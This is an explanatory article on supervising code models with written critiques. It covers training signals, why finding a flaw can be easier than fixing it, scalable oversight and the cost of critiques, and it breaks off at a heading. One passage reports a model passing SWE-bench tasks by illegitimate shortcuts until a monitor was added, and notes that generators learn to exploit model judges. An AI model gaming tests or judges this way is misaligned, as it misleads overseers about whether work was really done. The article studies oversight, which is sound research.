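# Supervising code models with written critiques instead of corrected code

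## What does it mean to supervise a code model with critiques?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, usually from a description in plain language. Supervising one means judging what it writes and feeding that judgement back, either during training, to change the model, or during use, to change the current program. A supervisor can write a correct program for the model to imitate, or just mark the model's attempt as good or bad. A *critique*, which lies between the two, is a written statement of what is wrong with a piece of code, with or without advice on how to fix it.

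People can often see what is wrong with a program even when they couldn't fix it themselves, or couldn't fix it in the time they have. This makes critiques an attractive way to supervise a code model if they meet three conditions. A critique must take less effort to write than the fix. It must be right, because a critic can report a bug that doesn't exist or miss a real one. And a person or a model must be able to use it to correct the code, since the critique is written in English and can't be run.

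The *generator* is the model that writes the code. The *critic* is the person or model that writes the critique, and the *judge* is the person or model that accepts, rejects or scores the code. One model may fill more than one of these roles.

### How code models learn

A code model first learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large collection of existing programs. Developers then train it further on the behaviour they want. The most direct way is to give it demonstrations, which pair a task with a correct program, and adjust the model so that each token of that program becomes more likely. A demonstration that a person makes by correcting a faulty program is called a *rewrite*. Demonstrations teach the model a lot because every token carries a little information about what valid code looks like. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a paper on the theoretical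 limits of machine learning, contrasts them with a pass-or-fail mark, which only filters finished programs and gives no guidance on the steps that lead to one.

Reinforcement learning is based on marks of that kind. The model writes its own attempts, and training makes those with high marks more likely and those with low marks less likely. For code, the marks mostly come from *unit tests*, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on such training. For programs written from a description, it recommends using test results as the main reward wherever tests exist and reserving preferences for secondary goals.

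Researchers use the same tests to measure a model. Its *pass@1* is the share of tasks on which a single attempt passes all the tests. In practice, researchers sample many attempts at each task, compute the fraction that pass, and average these fractions over all tasks. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) measured a pass@1 of 31% for CodeGen-Mono, a tiny model by present standards, on a set of beginner Python exercises. With ten attempts per task, the chance that at least one passed rose to 63%, so the model could solve many tasks that it did not solve reliably.

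A common reinforcement learning method, *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task. *ExecuCritic* (2026), which adds a critic to this kind of training, writes the "advantage" of attempt i as

A_i = (R_i − μ_R) / σ_R

where R_i is 1 if the attempt passes all the tests and 0 if it does not, and μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets roughly +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task, however close some of the attempts came.

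Unit tests don't measure whether code is readable or does what the user had in mind. To judge such qualities, people compare two outputs and pick the better one, and developers train a *reward model* to predict judgements like these as a quality score. *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is this general kind of training, which steers a model towards outputs that people rate highly. A reward model can also stand in for tests. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes one trained on preference data built on verified programming problems. On a set of 24,000 problems, its scores were a better training signal than the test results themselves, while the scores of two rival reward models were not.

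### One faulty program, four signals

Chen and colleagues took their exercises from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of 974 short tasks with three unit tests each. One task asks for a function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The description includes one of the tests as an example: for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7 the answer should be 37. The model's faulty attempt was this:

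```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The program sorts the list from lowest to highest and adds the first three entries. This gives the correct answer on the example, 7 + 10 + 20 = 37, but the program doesn't exclude zero and negative numbers, as the word "positive" requires. Given the list 4, 0, 9, −2, 6, it adds −2, 0 and 4 and returns 2, when the right answer is 4 + 6 + 9 = 19.

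A pass-or-fail score for this program is a single 0. It doesn't show the generator which line is wrong, which input exposed the error, or that the error involves negative numbers. The score also depends on the choice of tests. The program would have scored 1 on the example in the task description, so it must have failed one of the two tests that the researchers held back, and that test's list must contain a zero or a negative number.

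To give a preference, an annotator would compare this program with a second attempt and choose one. If the second attempt leaves out the negatives, the annotator prefers it, and the generator receives one more bit of information without anyone having to write a test. If the second attempt has the same fault, which is quite likely when one model wrote both, the annotator has to choose on some other ground, such as neatness, and the resulting label contains no information about the bug.

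The critique that Chen and colleagues print is two sentences long and contains no code. The first sentence describes the error, which is that the code adds up the smallest three numbers, "not the smallest 3 positive numbers". The second gives the fix: "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." A competent programmer could act on this critique at once, and so could a model that has learned to follow such comments.

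The fourth signal is the corrected program in full:

```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst = [n for n in lst if n > 0]   # the added line
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

Corrected code is called a rewrite if a person writes it and a *refinement* if a model writes it after reading the critique. The two can be identical, but they require different human labour.

Writing a critique instead of a correction clearly saves little effort in this example, because the missing line is shorter than the critique and anyone who can write the critique can probably write the line. The case for critiques rests on larger programs, where Chen and colleagues argue that a repair may also involve restructuring the code, looking through documentation and testing the result.

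*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places the signals on a range from scores and preferences, which carry a single bit per attempt, to demonstrations, which convey a whole solution but take a lot of work to collect. Written feedback falls in the middle because it can locate an error, name the requirement that the code violates or suggest a change, and still takes less work than a complete answer. Signals that convey more also take more work to produce. Tests take little effort to run once they exist, a preference requires someone to read the attempts, and a rewrite requires someone who can do the task.

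The ordering holds for critiques that are correct and specific. A generator might learn more from a failed test than from a vague critique such as "Handle the edge cases better." A mistaken critique is worse than a vague one because it directs the generator to fix code that was already correct.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, judges a training signal by three criteria: whether it is easy to produce in bulk, how much of the user's intention it reflects, and whether it stays reliable once a model is training against it. The paper finds that each familiar signal falls short on one of them. Unit tests are easy to produce and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges are also easy to produce and cover more, but a generator learns to exploit them as it improves. Expert human review is faithful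 and robust but always scarce. Tests can be exploited too. On three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, one of the team's models resolved 28.57% of the tasks by illegitimate shortcuts until the team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor on the model's behaviour. The same trade-off presumably applies to critiques: models can write plenty of them, but these are easier to exploit than the dependable but scarce critiques that experts write.

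### Three uses of a critique

Critiques can help produce better training data. The generator writes a faulty program, a critic comments on it, a model uses the comment to revise the program, and the generator then trains on this refinement as if it were a demonstration. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), the method of Chen and colleagues, works this way and uses unit tests to discard refinements that still fail. The finished model works without critiques, which is useful because people mostly want a good program at the first attempt. The extra step of training on the refinement is also necessary. When Song and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to whole exchanges of attempt, feedback and second attempt, the second attempts improved but the first ones hardly did.

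A critique can also help a judge score code. The judge reads the program and the critique together and gives a verdict, and nobody has to repair the code. The judge may be a person or a model. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used human judges, mainly for summaries of texts. The critic in *ExecuCritic* acts as both critic and judge, returning a written critique and a score between 0 and 1. Such scores can then train a reward model or the generator itself. A score may therefore depend on a critique that the generator never receives, and if the critique is wrong, later unit tests won't necessarily catch the error.

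Finally, critiques can guide revisions while the model is in use. In *SCOPE* (2026), a critic model reads the task and a first program and writes a structured critique, which the coding model uses to revise the program. Human comments can do the same job. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that revises its changes when developers comment on particular lines. This improves the program without changing the model, so the next program needs its own critique.

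A critic that works well for one of these uses may work badly for another. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) draws this lesson from building OpenAI's automated code reviewer. In training, the team wants checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they also raise false alarms. A reviewer for working programmers has to comment sparingly, because people soon bypass a tool that wastes their time.

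### Where the idea came from, and why it matters now

The idea goes back to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on users' feedback and then using it to train an agent. They assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Unlike a demonstrator, an evaluator does not already have to be good at the task, so in principle people could train a model to do things they cannot do themselves. RLHF relies on the same assumption. Saunders and colleagues extended it to written critiques for cases where evaluation is also too hard. A person may be able to confirm a bug that a model has pointed out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

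Supervising a code model with critiques belongs to the field of *scalable oversight*, which looks for methods that help people correctly judge AI output they could not judge unaided. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human supervision and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may be better than people at the task. Trębacz gives a practical version for code in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, saying that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Chen and colleagues call their method a "weak version of scalable oversight" because the overseers improve the model by evaluating its programs, without having to write new ones.

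Code production is currently well ahead of review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, within a year, the average change submitted by a person more than doubled in length and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, while the share reviewed within a day fell. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms and found that coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% without a statistically significant rise in finished work. They attribute this to code review, which took longer and involved more comments and revisions.

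Human critics alone cannot close that gap. A person who writes a critique doesn't have to write the fix, but they still have to read the code, and time for reading code has become scarce. Researchers are therefore interested in using models as critics.

The Qwen Team also doubts the original bet. In *The Verification Horizon*, it argues that coding agents now produce complex programs so easily that checking them reliably has become harder than writing them, the reverse of what Leike and colleagues assumed. It attributes much of the difficulty to requests that only partly state what the user wants. The fault in the three-numbers program is easy to spot because the task includes the word "positive". If the user had wanted only positive numbers but hadn't said so, a critic reading the same three lines would have had nothing to object to.

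## Why should finding a flaw be easier than fixing it, and when is it not?

A single input can prove a program wrong, but a fix has to work on every input. To state this formally, let p(x) be the output of program p on input x, and let S(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable output for x. Then

p is wrong if S(x, p(x)) is false for some x

p′ is a correct fix if S(x, p′(x)) is true for every x

The list 4, 0, 9, −2, 6 is enough to show that the three-numbers program is wrong. The corrected version gives the right answer on that list, but this doesn't prove it correct, because it might fail on another. For example, if a list has only two positive numbers, the corrected version adds those two, and the task description doesn't specify whether it should.

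Showing that code has a flaw takes less evidence than showing that a fix is correct, but that evidence may still be hard to find. Suppose a function takes one 64-bit number and fails on only one value. Anyone who knows that value can demonstrate the flaw by running the function once, but a tester trying a billion values a second might need 585 years to find it.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

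Arguments about whether judging is easier than doing often run together four different tasks.

| Task | Claim to establish | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | p fails on some x | A search through inputs, or a careful reading of the code |
| Checking a named flaw | p fails on this x | One run and a look at the output |
| Certifying | p fails on no x | A proof, or a test of every input |
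| Writing the fix | p′ fails on no x | Writing p′ and then certifying it |

A critic finds flaws, and a judge reads the critique and checks those flaws. Ideally, a judge would certify a program before accepting it, but in practice most do much less.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work grows with their size, supports some comparisons between these tasks. If inputs have a bounded length, and it is quick to run the program and judge one output, then it is also quick to check a claimed flaw. Finding a flaw is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe the unproved conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems in NP are far harder to solve than to check. If they are right, finding a flaw is far harder than checking one in the worst case.

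A search guaranteed to find any flaw would also certify every program in which it found none. A perfectly reliable critic would therefore have to do all the work of certifying that programs are correct. Critics can get by with less work only because they are allowed to miss flaws.

In the worst case, writing a fix is at least as hard as certifying that a program is correct, since the fix must itself be right on every input. But the worst case covers all possible programs and specifications. Theory doesn't determine whether the flaw in a particular program takes longer to find than to fix, and whether critiques save effort depends on that comparison.

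### What a limited judge can verify

One way to avoid certifying a program is to judge only the outputs it produces. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) traces this idea to work by Blum and Kannan, and by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, in the mid-1980s. Blum and Kannan's checker receives a program p and an input x, and may also run p on other inputs. If p is correct on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. If p(x) is wrong, it must reject with high probability. If p(x) is right but p is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

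Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a well-known check of this type for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. It tests whether C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B by comparing A(Br) with Cr, where r is a random vector of zeros and ones. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so twenty rounds with new random vectors miss an error less than once in a million.

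The check detects an error without locating the faulty line, so it gives a programmer less information than a critique would. It also relies on matrix algebra. Most software has no such structure, so someone has to describe in words what is wrong.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, considered a judge who can only do quick computations but has help from more capable debaters. If one debater supplies evidence, the judge can settle questions in NP. If two debaters argue opposite sides in turn and both play optimally, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

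When the argument is applied to code, one debater offers a program p′ and claims it is correct on every input. The opponent names an input x on which p′ supposedly fails, and the judge runs p′ on x. If p′ passes, and the opponent would have found a failing input if one existed, the judge can accept p′ without checking any other input. But the result assumes optimal play. If a real opponent misses a failing input, the judge will accept a faulty program. The judge must also be able to tell whether the output on x is acceptable.

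### Where the saving comes from in practice

Programmers rarely search through inputs blindly. They read the code and form an idea of what is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues assume that stating this idea is often less laborious than acting on it. Roughly,

effort of a critique = diagnosis + explanation

effort of a fix = diagnosis + redesign + editing + testing

A reviewer has to diagnose a flaw whether they critique the code or correct it, so a critique saves only the work that comes after diagnosis, less the effort of explaining the problem. If a programmer takes two days to trace a memory leak to one missing line, writing a critique instead of adding the line saves almost no time. If a reviewer sees at a glance that a program stores passwords as readable text, a critique saves a lot of work, because the repair involves the login code, the database and every existing account.

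Chen and colleagues' annotations are a poor test of this assumption because the researchers told annotators to choose faulty programs that looked relatively easy to correct and to make as few edits as possible, so the annotations leave out most of the laborious repairs that the argument relies on.

### When the advantage shrinks or reverses

*The Verification Horizon* argues that specifications are always somewhat vague. When a specification is vague, nobody can be certain which outputs are acceptable, and people can disagree about whether a named flaw is a flaw at all. Writing a precise specification may not save work either. The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, includes the example of an app developer who receives a large piece of C code from a contractor. Formal verification software can in principle prove that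 the code does what the developer wants, but expressing those requirements in the software's language can take as much work as writing the code.

Omissions cause a different difficulty because there is no faulty line to notice when required behaviour is missing. To discover that an upload function never limits file size, a critic has to think of file size unprompted. That means going through everything the function should do, which is a good part of the work of designing it.

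When faults are spread over many lines, describing them may or may not be easier than fixing them. If a program uses local time in thirty places where it should use universal time, the critique takes one sentence and the fix takes thirty edits. If several separate mistakes interact, the critic has to work out how each contributes, and a full explanation may be as long as the corrected code. Such a critique may also be harder to use. The model that Chen and colleagues trained to revise programs was less effective when a comment covered more than one bug.

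Sometimes the easiest fix is to ignore the faulty program and write a new one. A commenter on Wentworth's post observes that people who write code can stay within methods they understand, but people who check it have to deal with whatever the author chose to do. Writing a new program requires no diagnosis, so the comparison of efforts above no longer applies.

### Do models debug or start again?

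*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examines whether language models take this shortcut. The researchers took correct programs from existing collections, had models insert bugs, and kept only the bugs that made a program fail its tests. They then combined up to four one-line bugs in a program, at least three lines apart. Removing examples that nearly every model solved perfectly left 5,751 faulty programs, which the researchers told nine models to repair with minimal edits.

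Besides running the tests, the benchmark scores each repair on recall and precision. Recall is the share of inserted bugs that the model fixed. To check whether it fixed a particular bug, the designers take the reference solution, substitute the model's edits for that one bug, and run the tests. Precision is the share of edited lines that were necessary to fix the bugs, with an allowance for slightly longer fixes. A model that corrects a one-line bug but changes ten lines passes the tests with a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%.

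| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Programs passing all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

DeepSeek's model passed the tests more often than any other, but more than half of its edits were unnecessary. When models had three tries and could see the tests and error messages, they fixed more bugs but became no more precise. The coding agent Claude Code reached a precision of only about 50%.

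A second set of 484 programs contains bugs that span several lines, some of them in files from real software projects. GPT-5.5 repaired 84.3% of these with a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 75.8% with a precision of 77.8%. Both models have since been superseded, but the gap between passing tests and editing precisely clearly persisted beyond one generation of models.

Complete rewrites were less common than the paper's subtitle, "Is Your Model Debugging or Regenerating?", suggests. The designers inspected a sample of repairs that passed the tests and fixed every bug but included needless edits. Of these, 7.8% regenerated the whole program, while 66.8% changed code that was already correct. A model with low precision may still be able to locate a bug, since it may find the line and then tidy up everything around it. Precision also depended heavily on the instructions. Without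 the request for minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's stayed below 20%. So a passing fix is weak evidence that a model could have written an accurate critique, at least for programs short enough to rewrite.

The failed repairs, however, illustrate why finding a flaw can be easier than fixing it. In 39.2% of those the designers inspected, the model had fixed every original bug but introduced a new one. A critique that identified the original bugs would have been correct, but the fix also had to avoid breaking the rest of the code.

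### Is evaluation easier than generation in general?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the optimistic answer in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), calling it a "really general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation. His main example is code. People are poor at finding bugs, which is why so much software has them, but they can much more easily confirm a bug if a model names the line and an input that triggers it.

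This is a sound argument that checking a named flaw is easier than finding one, but it doesn't show that certifying code is easier than writing it. Leike concedes that an assistant may miss problems in a large program, and says that evaluation is easier than generation there if the assistant is perfect at finding bugs. He also accepts exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he claims more narrowly that evaluation is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

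In one exchange in the talk, Leike is asked about a bug that only a complicated test case can prove. The judge has to trust the test, which is also code and may be wrong. Leike suggests having another assistant look for bugs in the test. This works only if the checking eventually reaches something a person can judge unaided. He describes knowing when to trust the assistant as an open problem.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* supports Leike's view with the example of a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to code, although one can quickly see whether it works. But a quick look only checks what a visitor can see. Establishing that no visitor can ever read another's private messages requires ruling out every possible sequence of requests.

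Wentworth argues the opposite in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the popular intuition comes from NP problems, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. The example compares writing a program of one's choice with certifying any program someone else might supply. Security has the same structure, and the discussion under the post includes the claim that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

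Commenters raise two good objections. The first is that a supervisor who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a clearer one. This is practical for code, but it rejects some correct programs and fails against a program designed to look clear when it isn't. The second is that a security hole may be very hard to find but easy to confirm once someone has described it. The commenter who makes this point had looked at results from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise when pointed out. Someone warns in reply that people would mostly fail to notice any flaws they couldn't confirm. In software, however, whoever reports a hole can settle the dispute by carrying out the attack, so nobody has to follow the reasoning.

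Leike is right that checking is easier than finding, and Wentworth is right that certifying can be harder than writing, but neither claim implies that a critique takes less effort than a fix. They disagree about how many important flaws will go unnamed. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that people who delegate work often get poor results because they don't know what to pay attention to, and he expects the same when people delegate research to AI. A critic can help a customer who has never thought about how an app stores passwords, because the customer will understand the problem once the critic names it. But it can't help with a flaw that neither of them thinks to look for, and another commenter notes that no number of rounds of naming and fixing problems can establish that none remain.

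### The gap depends on the task

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a language model judges answers and how well it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds in *The Future of Facts*. Computational gaps come from problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Aesthetic gaps are like the gap in a reader who can recognise great prose but can't write it. Factual gaps are the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. Code can involve all three, since a programmer has to work out an algorithm, judge whether the result is readable and remember what a library function is called.

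The paper measures only the gap between recognising facts and producing them. The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed as they saw the fact more often. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

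Commercial models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown a score instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Part of that difference comes from the question format, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a score. But the gap also varied with how much had been written about a subject. It was small for widely reported share prices, and for many old lottery draws the models could neither recall nor recognise the numbers. More reasoning before the answer didn't close the gap.

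A model's advantage as a critic may therefore be largest on material it has partly learned, such as a moderately popular programming library, and small on material it has learned very well or hardly at all. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this on code. They also found that models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. If this carried over to code, a model trained on a library's renamed function would use the new name in its own programs but still approve the old name when reviewing other people's.

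## How much cheaper is a critique in time and money?

Few researchers have timed people writing critiques, and fewer have also timed the same people writing the corrected version. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) did both in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, but for summaries of Reddit posts. For code, the most useful figures come from Chen and colleagues and from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, in which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's critic model CriticGPT and paid contractors to write critiques for comparison.

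| Study | Material | What people did | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Summaries | Chose the better of two | 61.5 seconds (mean) |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Summaries | Wrote a critique | 182.5 seconds (mean) |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Summaries | Wrote an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds (mean) |
| Chen and colleagues | Short Python exercises | Chose a faulty program, wrote a critique and a rewrite | 27 minutes (mean) |
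| McAleese and colleagues | Python answers from ChatGPT | Wrote a critique | About 50 minutes (median) |

No study that separately times a critique and a rewrite of the same code has come to light.

### What the timings compare

In the summary study, the same annotator wrote a critique, wrote an ideal summary and chose between two summaries for a given post. Writing the critique took 93% as long as writing the ideal summary, although the critique had only half as many tokens (20 against 41). Both tasks require reading the post and working out what a good summary needs, which presumably took most of the time. The 13-second difference is only about one and a half times its standard error if the two averages are independent, so it may be due to chance. Choosing between two summaries took a third as long as writing a critique.

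Critiques couldn't save much work on summaries, because the researchers capped summaries at 48 tokens and a new one took little effort to write. They also excluded any task that took longer than seven minutes. Critiques could save much more work when the alternative is repairing a large program. Still, the result is a reason not to judge the effort of writing a critique by its length.

Chen and colleagues paid an average of $23 per sample, or about $51 an hour. A tenth of the samples took under 4 minutes, and another tenth took over 43. Each annotator wrote the critique before the rewrite, so they had already diagnosed the code's problems when they began to fix them. Even separate timings for the two steps would therefore have understated how long a rewrite takes from scratch.

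The contractors in the CriticGPT study had a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and consult manuals. Their median time for a critique alone was 50 minutes, nearly twice the average for a critique and a rewrite together in the earlier study. This doesn't show that critiques take longer than fixes, because the tasks were different. The annotators in the earlier study knew that the programs failed their tests and could pick one that looked easy to correct. The contractors had longer, more realistic answers and had to find the problems themselves, sometimes in code that used libraries they didn't know. They probably spent most of their time diagnosing the code, which they would also have had to do to fix it.

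### A break-even sum

A critique that takes less time than a rewrite can still be the more expensive way to get training data. A rewrite that passes the tests is ready to use, but a critique only produces a training example if a model can turn it into a passing refinement. None of these studies calculates the break-even point, so the sum below is an illustration and not a published result. A critique is cheaper per usable example if

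c / p + m < r

where c is the cost of the critique, p is the share of critiques that yield a passing refinement, m is the cost of running the model and the tests for each usable example, and r is the cost of a rewrite.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, p was 61%, with 30 attempts at each refinement. If m is close to zero, a critique must take less than 61% as long as a rewrite to be worthwhile. If a rewrite takes 10 minutes, a 6-minute critique works out at 9.8 minutes per usable example, slightly less than the rewrite, but a 7-minute critique works out at 11.5 minutes. If critiques of code took 93% as long as rewrites, as they did for summaries, at least 93% of them would have to succeed.

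In terms of the steps of the work, a critique costs D + E and a rewrite costs D + R, for diagnosis, explanation and repair. With m at zero, the critique is cheaper if

R > D × (1/p − 1) + E/p

At 61%, a critique saves time only if the repair takes longer than 0.64 times the diagnosis plus 1.64 times the explanation. If a memory leak takes two days to trace, the repair would have to take more than a day and a quarter. Passwords stored as readable text take very little time to diagnose, so almost any serious repair is long enough.

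The same formula gives a rough idea of how the 27 minutes would have to be divided. The critiques in that study averaged 69 words. If writing one took three minutes once the annotator understood the bug, the repair would have to take more than about 12 of the remaining 24 minutes. That seems doubtful for small corrections to short exercises but quite plausible for a change that affects several files.

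The assumption that other costs are near zero did not hold in the original experiment. The researchers first trained a model to revise programs, using 44 samples for which people had written both a critique and a rewrite. People spent about 20 hours writing these, at 27 minutes per sample. The model produced 78 usable examples, so its training data added about 15 minutes, or $13, to each. General-purpose models can now revise code from written comments without this preparation, and a larger project would spread the cost over more examples.

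The 61% could also be too high or too low. It covers only critiques that the researchers had checked by hand and found correct, so unchecked critiques would presumably do worse. But people's rewrites sometimes fail the tests too, so the time or money spent per rewrite should be divided by the share that pass. If 80% of rewrites passed, a critique could take up to 76% as long as a rewrite without taking more time per usable example. The calculation also gives every usable example equal weight. If the critiques that fail are mostly about harder programs, the method saves money partly by leaving those programs out of the training data.

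### Paying different people to criticise and to fix

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had separate groups of annotators critique and edit a large collection of model responses, including code. Three to five annotators per response each wrote a critique of 2 to 10 sentences, without help from language models. The researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most about how helpful the response was, because the outliers they had inspected tended to be mistaken. The second group then edited the response using the critiques.

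The published data contain critiques of 18,404 coding responses, but edits of only 3,548. This is partly because the researchers did not send responses for editing if most annotators had rated them perfectly helpful, since there was nothing to improve, or not helpful, since they would need rewriting entirely. They also skipped prompts that called for responses of more than 2,000 words, because these took more effort than their contracts with the annotation companies covered. The collection therefore leaves out many of the cases where a critique might save the most work.

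The paper doesn't give a price or a time per critique or edit. Pay varied with the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and coding annotators needed a relevant degree or experience in software engineering. Length gives only a rough idea of the work involved. A critique of a coding response averaged 519 characters, while the edited response averaged 3,026, or 782 more than the original. Wang and colleagues think editors were adding comments, explanations and support for unusual cases, which means that many of these edits did more than repair a fault.

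Separating the roles also exposed a problem with asking one person to both critique and edit. In the early stages, some editors ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought necessary. The researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements and found that the critics were right much more often than the editors. Their explanation is that an editor who admits to a serious flaw then has to fix it, while a critic can report it without having to do more work. Edits that ignored the critiques shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, whereas later edits that followed them added an average of 33. The researchers suggest that deleting text was easier than writing it.

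The explanation about incentives is an inference from inspected samples, and nobody has tested it by varying the editors' pay or workload. The published examples of bad edits cover general and scientific questions but not code. Still, programmers who have to fix every fault they report face the same incentive. If it affects them too, a rewrite may take little time and money partly because its author fixed only the easy faults. Comparing its cost with that of a critique that honestly reports the faults its author found would then make critiques look worse than they are.

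Each additional independent critic adds expense, because that person has to read and diagnose the code again. If a project buys three critiques per program and 61% of programs end up with a passing refinement, each critique must take less than about 20% of the time of a rewrite to save time overall. Three critiques might raise the success rate, but even if every program ended up with a passing refinement, each critique would still have to take less than about 33% of the time of a rewrite.

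### The price of a model's critique

Models can write critiques for much less than people charge. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a model revises its programs over up to ten rounds of feedback. The weakest model needed the most feedback, 15,905 critiques from GPT-4o, which cost $215, or about 1.4 cents each. The paper estimates that people would have charged $14,792 for the same number, or about 93 cents each.

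The human cost is estimated from an assumed 96 seconds per critique, a time taken from an earlier study, and the average hourly wage in the US private sector, $35.04. At the same wage, the critiques would cost about $464,000 if each took 50 minutes, as it did for the CriticGPT contractors. The estimate could therefore be much too low for realistic code.

When writing expert-level feedback, GPT-4o also had a correct reference solution to compare with the faulty program, which a critic usually lacks. It therefore didn't have to work out unaided what the code should have done. This is reasonable in a benchmark that tests how well other models use feedback. For training data, it undermines the saving, because someone has already written or obtained a correct program for every task, and a developer could use those programs as demonstrations.

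Two human evaluators rated 55% of GPT-4o's simulated expert comments helpful, compared with 35% of comments that real users had written to ChatGPT. Those users weren't paid reviewers, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o's critiques were as good as the paid critiques that would have cost $14,792.

A model's critiques are cheap enough to be worth buying even if most of them fail. If only one in a hundred led to a passing program, the critiques would cost $1.35 per usable example, far below the $23 that Chen and colleagues paid per sample. The cost of generating and testing the refinements would then matter more than that of the critiques. This relies on good tests to discard the failures automatically. Without them, a person has to check the critique or the resulting code.

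That check can use up nearly all of the saving. *REVA* (2025) describes a tool for validating a language model's comments on programs. Participants took an average of 80 seconds per comment with the tool and 89 seconds with a simpler interface. Both are close to the 96 seconds that Han and colleagues assumed for writing a critique from scratch. At the same wage, checking all 15,905 critiques would cost between $12,300 and $13,800. This estimate is rough because the programs and the people differed between the studies, but it suggests that model critics save little money on short programs if a person has to approve every comment.

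Checking takes longer when the work is larger. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents on resolving software issues, three professional annotators checked an automated judge's verdicts at an average of one per hour. They had the issue description, a correct patch, the agent's patch and the logs from running it. They assessed verdicts and scores rather than written critiques, but confirming a critique of the same work would require reading much of the same material.

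Trębacz and colleagues include the cost of checking in their rule for when OpenAI's code reviewer should comment. They want comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves a programmer 30 minutes of later debugging, checking it takes a minute and a half, and a false alarm wastes another five minutes. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 19% chance of being correct. If checking takes an hour, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct. These times are invented, but they illustrate why the 1.4-cent price of generating a comment matters so little compared with the value of the programmer's time.

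### How little computation can a critic use?

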